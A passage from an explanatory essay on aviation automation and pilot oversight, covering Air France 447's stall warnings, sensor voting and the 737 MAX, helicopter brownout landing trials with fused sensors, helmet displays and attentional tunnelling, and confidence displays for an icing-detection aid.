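On an A330, the pilot's stick sends requests to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Under alternate law, which took over when the airspeed readings became unreliable, that limit disappears and the stick moves the roll controls more directly.

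In pitch, the stick felt much the same as before, but pulling it back could now stall the aircraft. The pilot pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds and climbed. The tailplane kept adjusting automatically to maintain what he commanded with the stick. From 2:10:51, it moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. In a BEA simulation with nobody touching the stick, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its altitude changed little.

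The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds. By about 2:10:36 it was right again, but the aircraft had lost about 50 knots. The continuous stall warning began some 15 seconds later. Most of the bad data that started the emergency had cleared before the aircraft stalled.

### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

The A330's stall warning compares the angle of attack with a threshold that depends on the Mach number. In cruise, the angle is only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold. The warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds, for less than a second each time. It should have lasted longer, but the iced probes had produced abnormally low Mach numbers, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. This cut the real warning short and made it sound like a false alarm.

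At 2:10:51 the warning began again and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the angle of attack was above 40 degrees, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the warning stopped.

The stall warning stopped because all three measured airspeeds had fallen below 60 knots. Below that speed, the airflow may be too weak to turn the angle-of-attack sensors reliably, so the computers treat them as invalid and give no stall warning. This rule prevents false alarms, but here it made the warning misleading. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the airspeed rose, the sensors became valid and the warning started again. A crew judging their actions by the alarm would have concluded that pushing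 was a mistake. Flying magazine reported that the investigators recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

The crew had 46 seconds from when the autopilot disconnected until the continuous warning began, and about 100 seconds until the aircraft was falling at an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. Nobody can say exactly when recovery became impossible. The BEA could simulate the flight only up to 2:10:54, because flight tests had never covered the conditions that followed. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

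### Silent continuation or abrupt handover

The two designs failed in largely opposite ways. The 737's automation kept acting without the pilots' knowledge, while the Airbus's automation handed control to the pilots when their information was worst. But the two accidents were less different than this contrast suggests.

The crew of flight 1951 had several warnings and had named the faulty sensor. On flight 447, the attitude display and thrust settings did not depend on the iced probes, and one of the pilots identified the problem almost at once. But neither crew worked out what the fault meant for the aircraft. On flight 1951 it meant that the throttles would stay closed, and on flight 447 that a familiar pull on the stick could now cause a stall. The out-of-the-loop problem made this harder to work out, since both crews had been watching automation that usually works.

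The accidents also don't show which response is safer, since most crews survived whichever one they faced. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Boeing estimated that 737s had 456 cases of false radio height without a failure warning in 2008 alone. Pilots reported that the throttles had closed wrongly in two cases that year. The two sets of figures can't be compared, because the BEA's come from selected flights with good records and Boeing's from an estimate. Pilots also underreported the false heights. The aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam had recorded 148 of them in 1,143 flights, and its pilots had written up only a few.

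Height above the ground probably matters more than whether the automation hands over suddenly or carries on silently. A crew suddenly handed control at 35,000 feet has time to think before doing much, unlike the crew of flight 1951, for whom the stall warning amounted to a sudden handover at 460 feet. Silent continuation is especially dangerous because it uses up the available time before the overseer knows it is limited.

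### Comparing sensors and taking a vote

With three sensors, software can usually tell which one is wrong. The A330's flight-control computers use the middle value, so if the probes give 272, 270 and 268 knots, they use 270. If ice reduces the third reading to 97, the middle value is still 270, and the computers reject the outlier and average the other two, giving 271. If a second probe then drops to 110, the remaining two disagree and the computers reject both. The vote is designed to do this, but it leaves the crew without an automatically selected speed.

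Two probes that fail in the same way are more dangerous. If the correct reading is 270 knots and the other two are 97 and 95, the middle value is 97 and the correct reading looks like the outlier. A further check on the A330 switches the control law if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second, so it would detect a sudden double failure but might miss a slow one. In two of the 13 earlier cases, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

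In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions as it climbed over Spain, and the computers rejected the third. The stall protection, which flight 447 had lost, then pushed the nose down in response to a stall that did not exist. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control by switching off part of the air-data system, which put the aircraft into alternate law and disabled the protection.

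Voting relies on sensors failing independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three probes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight. If the failures were independent, at least two probes would fail together on about three flights in a million. But if ice blocked all three on one flight in ten thousand, ice alone would cause such failures more than thirty times as often. A fourth identical probe would do little to help, because the same ice could block it too.

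With only two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right. Before the Amsterdam crash, some newer 737s had software that compared the heights from their two altimeters and let the autothrottle close the throttles for landing only if the heights were within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had a different manufacturer's autothrottle and could not use this software. Tests by the Dutch Safety Board showed that the comparison did not always prevent the fault. The newer autothrottle could act on heights that the altimeter had marked as not properly computed, much as the Royal Majesty's autopilot did not respond to the flag on its position.

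On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and did not compare it with the other. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Before the MAX carried passengers again, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and disable MCAS if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. US regulators also required simulator training. A US law of December 2022 requires a third, calculated source for the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings. Airlines must retrofit existing aircraft within three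 years of the certification of the largest version, the MAX 10.

### Flying without a measured speed

A backup estimate can replace the airspeed if it depends on different sensors. One method works backwards from lift. In steady flight,

V = √(2L / (ρ × S × C)),

where V is the speed through the air, L the lift (equal to the weight in level flight), ρ the density of the air, S the area of the wing and C the lift coefficient, which the manufacturer knows from flight tests for each angle of attack. No Pitot probe is involved. An error in the weight does limited damage, since a figure 10% too high makes the speed only about 5% too high.

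An error in the angle of attack matters more, especially in cruise. According to the BEA, a one-degree difference corresponds to about 5 knots near the ground but about 25 knots at cruising altitude. Airbus offers a backup speed scale based on the angle of attack, but tells crews to use the original version only below 25,000 feet, so it would have been of little use to flight 447 at first. On the A321, the frozen sensors would have made the scale wrong.

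Pilots can also control speed without extra equipment, because a given nose angle and thrust setting produce a roughly predictable speed at a given weight and altitude. A crew can set both from memory and then look up more exact values. For an A330 at high altitude, the memorised nose angle is 5 degrees. Flight 447 had been cruising at about 2.5 degrees, so the memorised values are meant to be used only until the crew has looked up the more exact ones.

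The method is sound, but crews rarely use it, and none of the 13 crews in the earlier cases did. The procedure called for the memorised actions if the safety of the flight was affected, which is hard to judge without a reliable speed. Some pilots thought the title, "unreliable airspeed", did not describe their situation, because they were sure the speeds were wrong. The crew of flight 1951 had no procedure to remember. When the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to consider one, the company replied that a checklist has to start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, and this one triggered no alert.

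Training has limited benefits. All three pilots of flight 447 had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the two copilots within the previous six months. But an exercise that pilots expect does not prepare them for the surprise of a real failure, and the crew did not recognise the problem. On flight 1951, the first officer had recently trained in responding to an approaching stall and reacted immediately. The captain had not been required to practise this for years. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed.

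The last remedy is for automation to stay engaged with less authority. It could use the sensors that still work to hold the wings level and keep the pitch and thrust where they were, while an alert shows the crew which measurement has failed and which functions no longer depend on it. The BEA's simulation suggests that, roll aside, this would have kept flight 447 near its altitude, and the automation would also have corrected the roll. The copilots would have had time to find the procedure.

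The A330 already did this with its engines. When the automatic thrust control disconnected, thrust stayed at its last value and a chime sounded every five seconds until a pilot took over. In five of the 13 earlier cases, thrust stayed locked for more than a minute. That is harmless if the engines are at cruise power, but if they were near idle, the aircraft would slow down, as flight 1951 did. Even a system that only holds its last output must therefore first check that the output is safe.

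## Landing a helicopter in a dust cloud with fused sensors and synthetic displays

Both airline crews in 2009 still had a working attitude display when they lost a reliable reading of height or speed. Helicopter pilots depend far more on looking outside, and they can lose that view within seconds over dry, loose ground. The rotor drives air down and out along the ground, lifting dust and sand into a cloud around the aircraft. Pilots call this brownout, or whiteout when it happens over snow. *Assessment of Brownout Mishaps in Military Rotorcraft* (Schwartz and Greer, 2018) lists the possible results as a collision, a crash landing or a dynamic rollover, in which a wheel or skid catches on the ground and the helicopter pivots over it.

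Pilots hold a hover by watching fixed objects outside, but in brownout they can see only moving dust. According to the U.S. Army's *Owning the environment*, the swirling dust gives pilots the illusion that they are moving even while hovering in place. A pilot who corrects for this false motion sets the helicopter drifting. Even a one-degree sideways tilt, if uncorrected, accelerates a hovering helicopter sideways at about 0.17 m/s². After ten seconds it is drifting at 1.7 m/s (3.3 knots) and has moved about 8.5 m, slightly more than the radius of a Black Hawk's rotor.

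*Study on Rotorcraft Safety and Survivability* (Couch and Lindell, 2010) reports that the US military lost 375 rotorcraft between October 2001 and September 2009, with 496 deaths. Enemy action caused 70 of the losses and accidents caused the other 305. *Degraded Visual Environment Mitigation Program NATO Flight Trials* (Fujizawa, Szoboszlay and colleagues) cites the same research for the finding that two leading causes together accounted for 43% of the accidental losses. These were controlled flight into terrain, where the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the degraded visual environment, where the crew can no longer see well enough outside to control the aircraft. Brownout is one kind of degraded visual environment, so it accounts for only part of that 43%. It also kills fewer people per crash than flying into a hillside, because the helicopter is slow and close to the ground.

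Accidents of this kind declined as crews gained experience in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Couch and Lindell judged that training and tactics alone would not bring the accident rate, which stood at 5.19 per 100,000 flight hours in the war zones, down to the official goal of 0.5. They recommended better displays for low-speed flight and flight controls that demand less of the pilot.

### From radar echo to landing symbol

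In September 2016 the US Army tested a combination of these remedies on a research Black Hawk, the EH-60L, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. It tried two sets of sensors. One, from Sierra Nevada Corporation, had a radar, a laser scanner and a long-wave infrared camera, and also flew in a European follow-up in 2017.

Each sensor's weakness comes from its wavelength. The radar works at 94 GHz, a wavelength of about 3 mm. Most dust grains are much smaller than that, so the waves pass through the cloud. The laser's light has a wavelength of around a thousandth of a millimetre, and the grains scatter it. But longer waves give a coarser picture. With an antenna 30 cm across, the radar's beam is about 2 m wide at a distance of 200 m, so a pole and a person next to it merge into one echo. The laser can separate them if the air is clear.

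Software fuses the radar and laser measurements with stored terrain data in a single three-dimensional model, using the stored data to fill in ground the sensors do not cover. The pilot's screen shows the terrain in grey, mixed with the infrared picture, and marks radar and laser returns as coloured dots. The display is partly synthetic, drawn from stored data and the aircraft's estimated position, and partly enhanced, using live sensors to show what the pilot cannot see. Dust blocks the infrared camera's view, so at Yuma the system paused or reduced the camera's input once the cloud had formed.

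The picture therefore mixes observations of very different ages. The terrain data may be years old. The laser measured the landing site before the dust rose, and the model stores those points, while the radar keeps measuring. The age of the data doesn't matter for a hill, but a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 15 m in ten seconds, nearly the full width of the rotor, and only the radar could show that movement once the dust had risen. The dots were coloured by height, so their colours did not show how old each measurement was.

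Pilots cannot easily judge from a picture alone how fast the ground is approaching. From about 1.5 km out, guidance software calculated a suitable forward speed and rate of descent, and symbols on the screen showed how far the helicopter was from each. Other symbols showed drift and acceleration, and an artificial landing pad appeared at the chosen spot. The pilot also heard spoken cues and felt vibrations from small motors in the seat, a belt and the shoulder harness.

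The Army also changed the controls. In a basic helicopter, moving the stick sets roughly how fast the aircraft tilts, and the pilot has to stop the tilt at the right moment. With the new software, the stick set the angle of tilt, and the software then held that angle. In a further mode, called coupled collective, a motor followed the descent guidance by moving the lever that controls lift and therefore height. Another function held the heading, so the pilot only had to manage horizontal speed.

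### Sixty-four landings in heavy dust

Four pilots made 64 landings and 55 precision hovers in heavy brownout, and all the landings were safe (Szoboszlay, Davis and colleagues, 2017, *Degraded Visual Environment Mitigation (DVE-M) Program, Yuma 2016 Flight Trials in Brownout*).

| At touchdown | Mean | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target point | 5.8 ft (1.8 m) | 22 ft (6.7 m) |
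| Sideways speed | 0.3 knots | 1.5 knots |
| Rate of descent | 97 ft/min (0.5 m/s) | 180 ft/min (0.9 m/s) |

The fastest sideways drift was less than half the speed that one degree of uncorrected tilt produces in ten seconds. Six times, the pilots were not flying well enough to continue, and they went around safely using the same cues. Fujizawa and colleagues later reported a total of 76 brownout landings at Yuma, with a mean error of 6.4 ft and two errors beyond 20 ft. They probably counted flights that the earlier figures left out, but the accuracy is much the same in both sets of figures.

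These accurate landings are impressive, but they give little evidence about whether the sensors can find obstacles. The Army had developed guidance that would use live sensor data to steer over an obstacle or refuse to land on one, but did not use it at Yuma because the sensors produced too many false returns (echoes where there was no object). Instead, the team entered the obstacles into the system beforehand. A crew landing in a war zone may have to discover a pole or parked vehicle on the way down.

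A stricter filter for false returns gives the pilot a cleaner picture but removes more real objects from it. Suppose a false echo appears at a given spot in 5% of scans, and the software accepts an object only after three scans in a row. If the false echoes are independent, the chance of accepting one falls to about one in 8,000. But a thin wire that reflects enough to show up in 60% of scans would pass the same test only 22% of the time. False echoes also aren't really independent, because a lump of dust can persist from one scan to the next.

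The pilots had little capacity left to find those objects themselves. They told the Army they were so busy following the guidance symbols that they could hardly interpret the sensor image. *Flight Testing of Coupled Collective toward Reducing Pilot Workload during Landing* (Lusardi, Fujizawa and Morford, 2017) describes the same trouble in earlier flights with the Brown-Out Symbology System (BOSS), a set of symbols that demanded the pilots' full concentration. This is a serious weakness in a design that depends on people to catch its errors. At Yuma, the pilots had least time for the sensor image, the only part of the display that could have revealed an obstacle nobody had entered.

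The Army measured touchdown errors with the helicopter's own navigation unit, which combines GPS with inertial sensors and also fed the flight controls. If the unit's position had been wrong, the guidance and the measurement could have been wrong together, as two positions were aboard the Royal Majesty. There is no sign that this happened at Yuma. But at the start of the German flights a few months later, the unit's GPS position was less accurate than it should have been because a cryptographic key had expired at the new year. The picture improved greatly after the team reloaded the key and went back to an older fusion method.

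### What the trial can and cannot establish

The Yuma trial shows that trained pilots can land in dust this way, but it can't show how many accidents the whole system would prevent, because nobody flew the same landings with ordinary instruments. There were no accidents in 64 landings, but at the usual 95% confidence level that result is still compatible with a true accident rate as high as 4.6% per landing, or about one in 22. No air force would accept that rate. The trial also provides less information than 64 unrelated landings would, because the same four pilots landed repeatedly at one prepared range.

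Earlier trials do not fill the gap. *3D-LZ Flight Test of 2013* (Savage, Goodrich and colleagues, 2014) reports that the same aircraft made 20 dust landings in 2009 and 55 in 2013, with seven pilots flying the 2013 landings. The equipment changed between trials, so better landings in a later one could have come from the sensors, the symbols, the controls or practice.

The evidence for the automated collective is stronger, because the Yuma pilots flew both with and without it. With it, they reported much lower workload on the Bedford scale, a ten-point rating based on how much spare capacity a pilot has left, and held their hover positions better.

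In Europe, twelve guest test pilots from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom flew the same helicopter in clear air. The researchers scored each approach as

S = 100 × [1 − (tx + ty + tz) / T],

where tx, ty and tz are the times spent outside the desired limits lengthways, sideways and vertically, and T is the length of the approach. If a pilot is outside the sideways limits for 10 seconds and the vertical limits for 5 seconds of a 60-second approach, the score is 75. The guest pilots averaged 66 on their first approach without the automated collective, 75 on later ones, and 90 with it.

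Part of the 15-point gain arises simply because the automation keeps the vertical error small. The benefit to touchdown accuracy was more modest. Every pilot flew the first landing without the automation, and the average error was 31 ft. Without the automation, it fell to 9.1 ft on the third and later landings, compared with 7.7 ft with the automation. Practice therefore accounts for most of the improvement in touchdown accuracy, and the main benefit of the automated collective is probably that it frees the pilot's attention. Some pilots used that attention to follow the speed symbols more closely, and others to study the sensor image.

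The automation also created a new dependence on a sensor. At the end of an automated landing, switches in the landing gear register the weight of the aircraft, and the motor then lowers the collective fully. When the team fitted skis for the snow flights in Switzerland, the skis partly compressed the landing gear, and the switches signalled that the helicopter was on the ground even when it was flying. The team noticed and disabled the function. A purely mechanical change had produced the same kind of error as the false height reading on Turkish Airlines flight 1951.

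The pilots preferred the spoken cues to the vibrations. At Yuma they rated the vibrations poorly and asked for them to signal only one direction of error at a time, with wider tolerances. The guest pilots in Europe called the vibrations distracting and tended to ignore them first when they were busy. In the Cranfield experiment, by contrast, a vibrating vest raised people's ratings of their own awareness. But those participants were only monitoring, and the vest pointed towards hazards, while the Black Hawk's motors signalled several kinds of flying error at once to someone already busy flying. Some of the guest pilots also found a spoken height call every 10 ft excessive, and they disliked calls that overlapped with other warnings.

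### The same sensors in fog, rain and snow

The European flights also exposed the Sierra Nevada sensors to other kinds of bad visibility.

| Conditions | Laser | Radar | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Obscured | No effect | Reduced |
| Rain | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Blowing snow | Obscured | No effect | Obscured |

Rain affects the radar because raindrops, unlike dust or fog droplets, are close in size to its wavelength. The results come from a few flights in mostly light rain and snow, and clear weather kept the team from adjusting the sensors further, so the sensors could perform better or worse elsewhere. The results still show why adding sensors doesn't guarantee a good picture. In blowing snow, effectively only the coarsest of the Black Hawk's three sensors was working. That sensor also picked up the ground beneath the snow, which could reveal a buried rock but makes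 the surface appear lower than where the skis will touch down.

A pilot would struggle to predict when objects would disappear from the picture. In clear air, a flat plate appeared as a dark patch in the infrared image but had no dots, because neither the radar nor the laser had detected it. In rain, the plate vanished from the infrared image too. A parked helicopter kept its infrared outline in the rain but lost most of its dots. An area without dots may therefore be empty, or it may contain something the sensors missed. The opposite error also occurred. The guest pilots described red dots that suddenly appeared during a hover as "disturbing", and they usually couldn't tell what a group of dots was unless it was a large object such as the helicopter.

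Fujizawa and colleagues recommend that the sensor system report how well each sensor is performing and a confidence value for the combined result. They propose that the guidance software use this information to adjust its commands. The pilot would need it as well, because a terrain picture drawn mainly from stored data looks just as reliable as one that three sensors have confirmed.

### Helmet displays in controlled experiments

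In a simulator, pilots can fly the same task with and without a display, and can crash without hurting anyone. In *Simulator study of helmet-mounted symbology system concepts in degraded visual environments* (Cheung, McKinley and colleagues, 2015), 13 Canadian military pilots took off and landed with three sets of helmet symbols: the set already used in their Griffon helicopters; BOSS, which had needed so much concentration in the Black Hawk; and the Helmet Display Tracking System (HDTS).

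Both newer symbol sets generally helped during departure. During landing, however, pilots held their heading less accurately with BOSS than with the old symbols. HDTS was the only set that brought them significantly closer to the landing point, and they preferred it. The choice and arrangement of symbols therefore matter a good deal, and a display designed for brownout can be worse than its predecessor on an important measure.

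*Helicopter pilot performance and workload in a following task* (Ledegang, van der Burg and colleagues, 2024) compared flying with and without a helmet display. Sixteen Dutch military pilots followed a manoeuvring speedboat in a simulator, each flying with and without the display in both clear air and fog. The boat made two unexpected manoeuvres, a sharp turn and a sudden stop. Like a dust landing, the task required pilots to fly accurately near the surface while looking outside, but they could still see the boat.

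In fog, pilots flew closer to the boat, and when it stopped they ended up lower and descended faster. The helmet display hardly improved their flying. In clear air, their altitude varied slightly more with the display (3.8 m) than without it (2.3 m). During the sharp turn, however, they kept the boat in the required direction 85% of the time with the display and 78% without. They also reported less workload with it and better awareness of the aircraft's speed, height and other flight values. When they ranked the four conditions by difficulty, they placed fog with the display close to clear air without it.

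In the opening phase, pilots turned their heads to the cockpit instruments about once every 21 seconds with the display, compared with once every 5.6 seconds without it. Ledegang and colleagues interpret this as more attention to the outside view, but head tracking cannot show whether someone facing the windscreen is looking at the boat or at the symbols in front of it. The pilots' own estimates suggest that they were often looking at the symbols. In fog, they estimated that they gave 49% of their attention to the helmet display and 43% to the outside view, compared with 35% and 58% in clear air. Relying more on the symbols in fog is sensible, but it could be dangerous if something unexpected appeared outside.

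### When the picture holds the pilot's attention

*Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980) describes an early experiment that demonstrated this danger. Eight airline pilots flew a Boeing 727 simulator in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. Each made 18 approaches with a head-up display, which projects flight symbols onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, and 13 with conventional instruments. They followed the approach path more accurately with the display in every condition.

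On some approaches, an unexpected obstacle stood on the runway. Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and less than 2 seconds without it, and two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the display. At a landing speed of 130 knots, an aircraft travels more than 130 m in two extra seconds. The display put the symbols in the pilots' line of sight to the runway, but this did not make the pilots take in both. The experiment had only eight pilots, and the display was new to them, but even a larger experiment could properly surprise each pilot only once.

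Synthetic displays add a further problem, because an object outside may be missing from the picture. In their 2009 paper "Attentional Tunneling and Task Management in Synthetic Vision Displays", the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander reviewed simulator experiments in which pilots followed a path drawn as a tunnel in the sky over computer-generated terrain. In some flights, an airship that was not in the display's database appeared ahead, visible through the windscreen. Some pilots flew on without noticing it, since the tunnel was easy to follow and showed a clear way ahead.

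Wickens and Alexander define attentional tunnelling as staying with one source of information or task for longer than is sensible, given the expected consequences of neglecting the others. By that definition, a pilot who looks only at the symbols is not necessarily tunnelling, because nothing useful is visible through the windscreen in a dust cloud. The error would be to ignore the sensor image, or to stay with the symbols after the dust has cleared enough to see. Experiments with aircraft on a visible runway therefore overstate the danger of tunnelling inside the cloud, and apply much better to the approach before it and the departure after it.

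Bad visibility also narrows pilots' attention, even without a new display. Geeseman (2016), in *Narrowing of Attention and Functional Field of View for Helicopter Pilots*, asked pilots landing a simulated CH-53 helicopter to report visual cues that appeared on the windscreen. When visibility was degraded, they noticed fewer cues and responded to them more slowly. A fair test of a display would have to measure whether it takes more attention than the dust already does.

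*Helicopter Flight in a Degraded Visual Environment* (Vreeken, Haverdings and Joosse, 2013), an eye-tracking experiment for Europe's aviation safety agency, suggests that the effect of a display aid depends on its design. The experiment tested simple aids for small helicopters, which will not be fitted with radar and a laser scanner and whose pilots are often inexperienced. The Malcolm Horizon projects a wide line of light to show where the horizon is. The "orange peel", a head-up symbol named for its shape, shows the aircraft's attitude and has an added bar for height. Pilots accepted both aids well. But when the danger was flying into the ground, the orange peel drew pilots' eyes away from scanning widely outside, even though they rated their safety and awareness as better with it.

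A terrain warning, which sounded an alarm when the calculated time to impact became too short, had a stronger effect. Pilots who had it spent 20% more time looking at their instruments and less time searching for obstacles. In one case the system failed to sound the alarm, and the helicopter crashed immediately. We can't estimate from one crash how often such a system would fail, but the pilots' reliance on the warning is similar to the Royal Majesty officers' reliance on their position alarm.

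### Ways of keeping the outside world in view

The simplest remedy is decluttering, which means removing symbols the pilot no longer needs. The guest pilots in Europe complained that much of the text and many of the numbers were clutter, and that exact figures tempted them to work unnecessarily hard at holding an exact height or speed. Simple shapes that showed drift were more useful. Fewer symbols hide less of the scene and leave the pilot fewer things to follow, although the tunnel experiments show that even an uncluttered path can hold someone's attention.

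Highlighting brings attention back to an object if the system has detected it. The coloured dots did this for height, and the pilots appreciated them. But people may stop searching for anything that isn't highlighted. In experiments that Michelle Yeh, Wickens and a colleague published in 1999, people looked for targets in a simulated landscape. When the display marked an ordinary target, they were more likely to miss a more important unmarked one nearby. The sensors produced many false returns at Yuma, and some real objects had no dots in the European flights, so highlighting alone would have been a weak defence.

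Live sensors can also check the stored terrain. If GPS puts a helicopter 520 m above sea level and its radio altimeter measures 60 m to the ground, the ground must be at 460 m. If the database has 430 m, either the database or one of the measurements is wrong, and the system can warn the pilot. A series of such checks over hilly ground can also reveal a position error, because the measured hills and valleys will not line up with the stored ones. Over a flat desert, though, a helicopter can be hundreds of metres from its estimated position without any mismatch. A radio altimeter also points downwards, so finding a crane ahead takes a forward-looking radar or laser, with the false returns that the Army struggled to remove.

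Aviation rules let a pilot on an instrument approach descend below a set height only after seeing certain references, such as the approach lights or the start of the runway. Since 2004, US rules have let suitably equipped crews use a live sensor image to see these references down to 100 ft above the runway, and a rule issued in December 2016 lets some of them use it all the way to touchdown. A synthetic picture of the runway does not qualify, which is sensible because it would look the same if another aircraft were parked there. The pilot therefore has to check the real scene while there is still time to climb away.

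It doesn't fully apply to brownout, because a runway tends to become easier to see as the aircraft descends, while a dusty landing site becomes harder to see as the helicopter stirs up the cloud. The useful time for the pilot to compare the picture with the site is before the dust rises. After that, the crew depends on whatever the radar can add and on the site not changing.

### Helicopters that fly themselves

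Some of this equipment has moved beyond trials. US special operations forces have bought Sierra Nevada's Degraded Visual Environment Pilotage System, which similarly combines sensors with stored terrain, for their Chinook and Black Hawk helicopters. Other programmes have automated the flying. In February 2022, a Black Hawk flew with nobody aboard at Fort Campbell in Kentucky, using software that the helicopter's manufacturer, Sikorsky, had developed with the US defence research agency DARPA.

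In August 2025, during an exercise in Michigan, a National Guard soldier used a tablet to direct missions flown by Sikorsky's experimental Black Hawk. That October, the company presented the U-Hawk, a version with no cockpit. These demonstrations show that a helicopter can follow a route and land under supervision, but they do not provide touchdown figures for heavy dust comparable to Yuma's, or a count of the obstacles that the sensors missed.

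Automatic flight would solve the Yuma pilots' main complaint, that following the speed symbols left them too little time to study the sensor image. The automated collective already gave some of the guest pilots that time. But false returns become more serious under automatic flight. A pilot can carry on despite a disturbing stray red dot, while software has to select whether to steer around it, abandon the landing or ignore it. An overseer with a tablet will also find it harder to judge that choice than a pilot on board, who can at least glimpse the ground through a gap in the dust. Symbols drawn over the remote picture don't help if the picture shows only dust.

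The overseer also needs a safe way to stop. A driverless car can often perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by braking to a halt, which leaves it in a safer state. A helicopter that stops its descent and hovers near the ground keeps raising dust, so it has to climb out through air that its sensors may not have checked since the approach. The guest pilots in Europe found the landing guidance easy to follow but pointed out that the system gave them none for take-off.

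## Telling pilots how sure an icing detector is

After the Black Hawk flights in Europe, Fujizawa and colleagues recommended that the sensor system report how confident it was in its picture. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had already tested whether such information helps pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, 30 instructor pilots flew with a simulated aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft and was right about 70% of the time.

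Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack. The tailplane normally pushes downwards to hold the nose up. If ice makes it stall, the nose drops, often after the pilot has extended the flaps. The pilot then has to pull back and retract the flaps, because pushing forward would make the dive steeper. In Aviation Week's *Instruction Needed For Tail Plane Icing, Part 1*, an experienced pilot admits to getting confused by training material at the point where the recovery becomes "just the opposite".

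The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to diagnose ice from changes in the aircraft's stability and performance. Crews normally have no such instrument. In 1994, an ATR 72 airliner crashed in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, killing 68 people. Its flight recorder had logged 96 quantities, which investigators used to find the cause, but nothing in the cockpit had analysed them for the crew during the flight.

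### What the confidence display changed

Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group of 15 knew only that the aid was 70% accurate overall. The other 15 also saw its current confidence, which varied between 89%, 50% and 25%. Taylor (2022) writes in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* that the display showed both the current level and how it had changed over time.

Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Pilots who did not see these changes tended to follow the aid too often.

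A hypothetical example shows how much pilots could gain from knowing the aid's confidence. Suppose that in 100 encounters the aid's confidence is 89% in 60 cases, 50% in 25 and 25% in 15, and that these figures match how often it is right. A pilot who always follows the aid is then right about 70 times. If the ice must be on either the wing or the tail, a pilot who does the opposite of the advice at 25% confidence is right about 77 times. If the pilot also relies on their own judgement at 50% confidence, and that judgement is right 60% of the time, the total rises to about 80.

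Taylor cites a definition by the researchers Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, in which a person overtrusts a system if they believe it is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. A pilot who is right 60% of the time and knows only the aid's average accuracy of 70% will overtrust it whenever its real accuracy drops to 50% or 25%, even though the pilot is right about the average.

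The trend probably helped especially with reversals. If a pilot pushes the nose down and the aircraft does not recover, the response may be wrong, or it may need a few more seconds. The response is more likely to be wrong if confidence has been falling since the diagnosis. But McGuirl and Sarter compared only two groups, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the trend from that of the current figure.

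*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that diagnosed the problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots who got wrong information did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. Sarter and colleagues concluded that a status display may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

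### Why a bare alarm means little when the event is rare

An alarm that only sounds or stays silent hides how likely it is to be right. Suppose that an icing alarm sounds on 95% of the occasions when there is dangerous ice, and also on 5% of the occasions when there is none. If dangerous ice is present on 1% of occasions, 10,000 occasions include 100 with ice and 9,900 without. The alarm sounds for 95 of the first and 495 of the second. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are true. In general,

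P(ice | alarm) = h × b / [h × b + f × (1 − b)],

where h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs at all. In freezing cloud, where dangerous ice might be present on 20% of occasions, the same alarm would be right 83% of the time. At a base rate of 1%, the designer would have to cut false alarms to just under 1% for even half the alarms to be true.

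People adapt to alarms that are usually false. In an experiment that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Pilots who treated the icing alarm this way would ignore about five in six, including some real ones, because they could not tell real alarms from false ones. Other people switch the system off. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites a pilot's view that pilots would probably switch off an automatic ground collision avoidance system after a single mistake.

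McGuirl and Sarter's pilots flew all their approaches in icing conditions, so the experiment did not test how pilots treat a confidence figure when icing is rare. A pilot who has seen only false alarms for two years may treat the figure very differently from one who encountered ice several times that morning.

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, gives different signals for different probabilities. In the icing example, the designer might reserve a red signal for 90 strong cases, of which 70 are real, and use amber for the other 500, of which 25 are real. Red is then right 78% of the time and amber 5%. The detector is no better than before, but pilots can respond to red at once and check amber when they have time. But amber still includes about a quarter of the real encounters, and pilots could learn to ignore amber signals.

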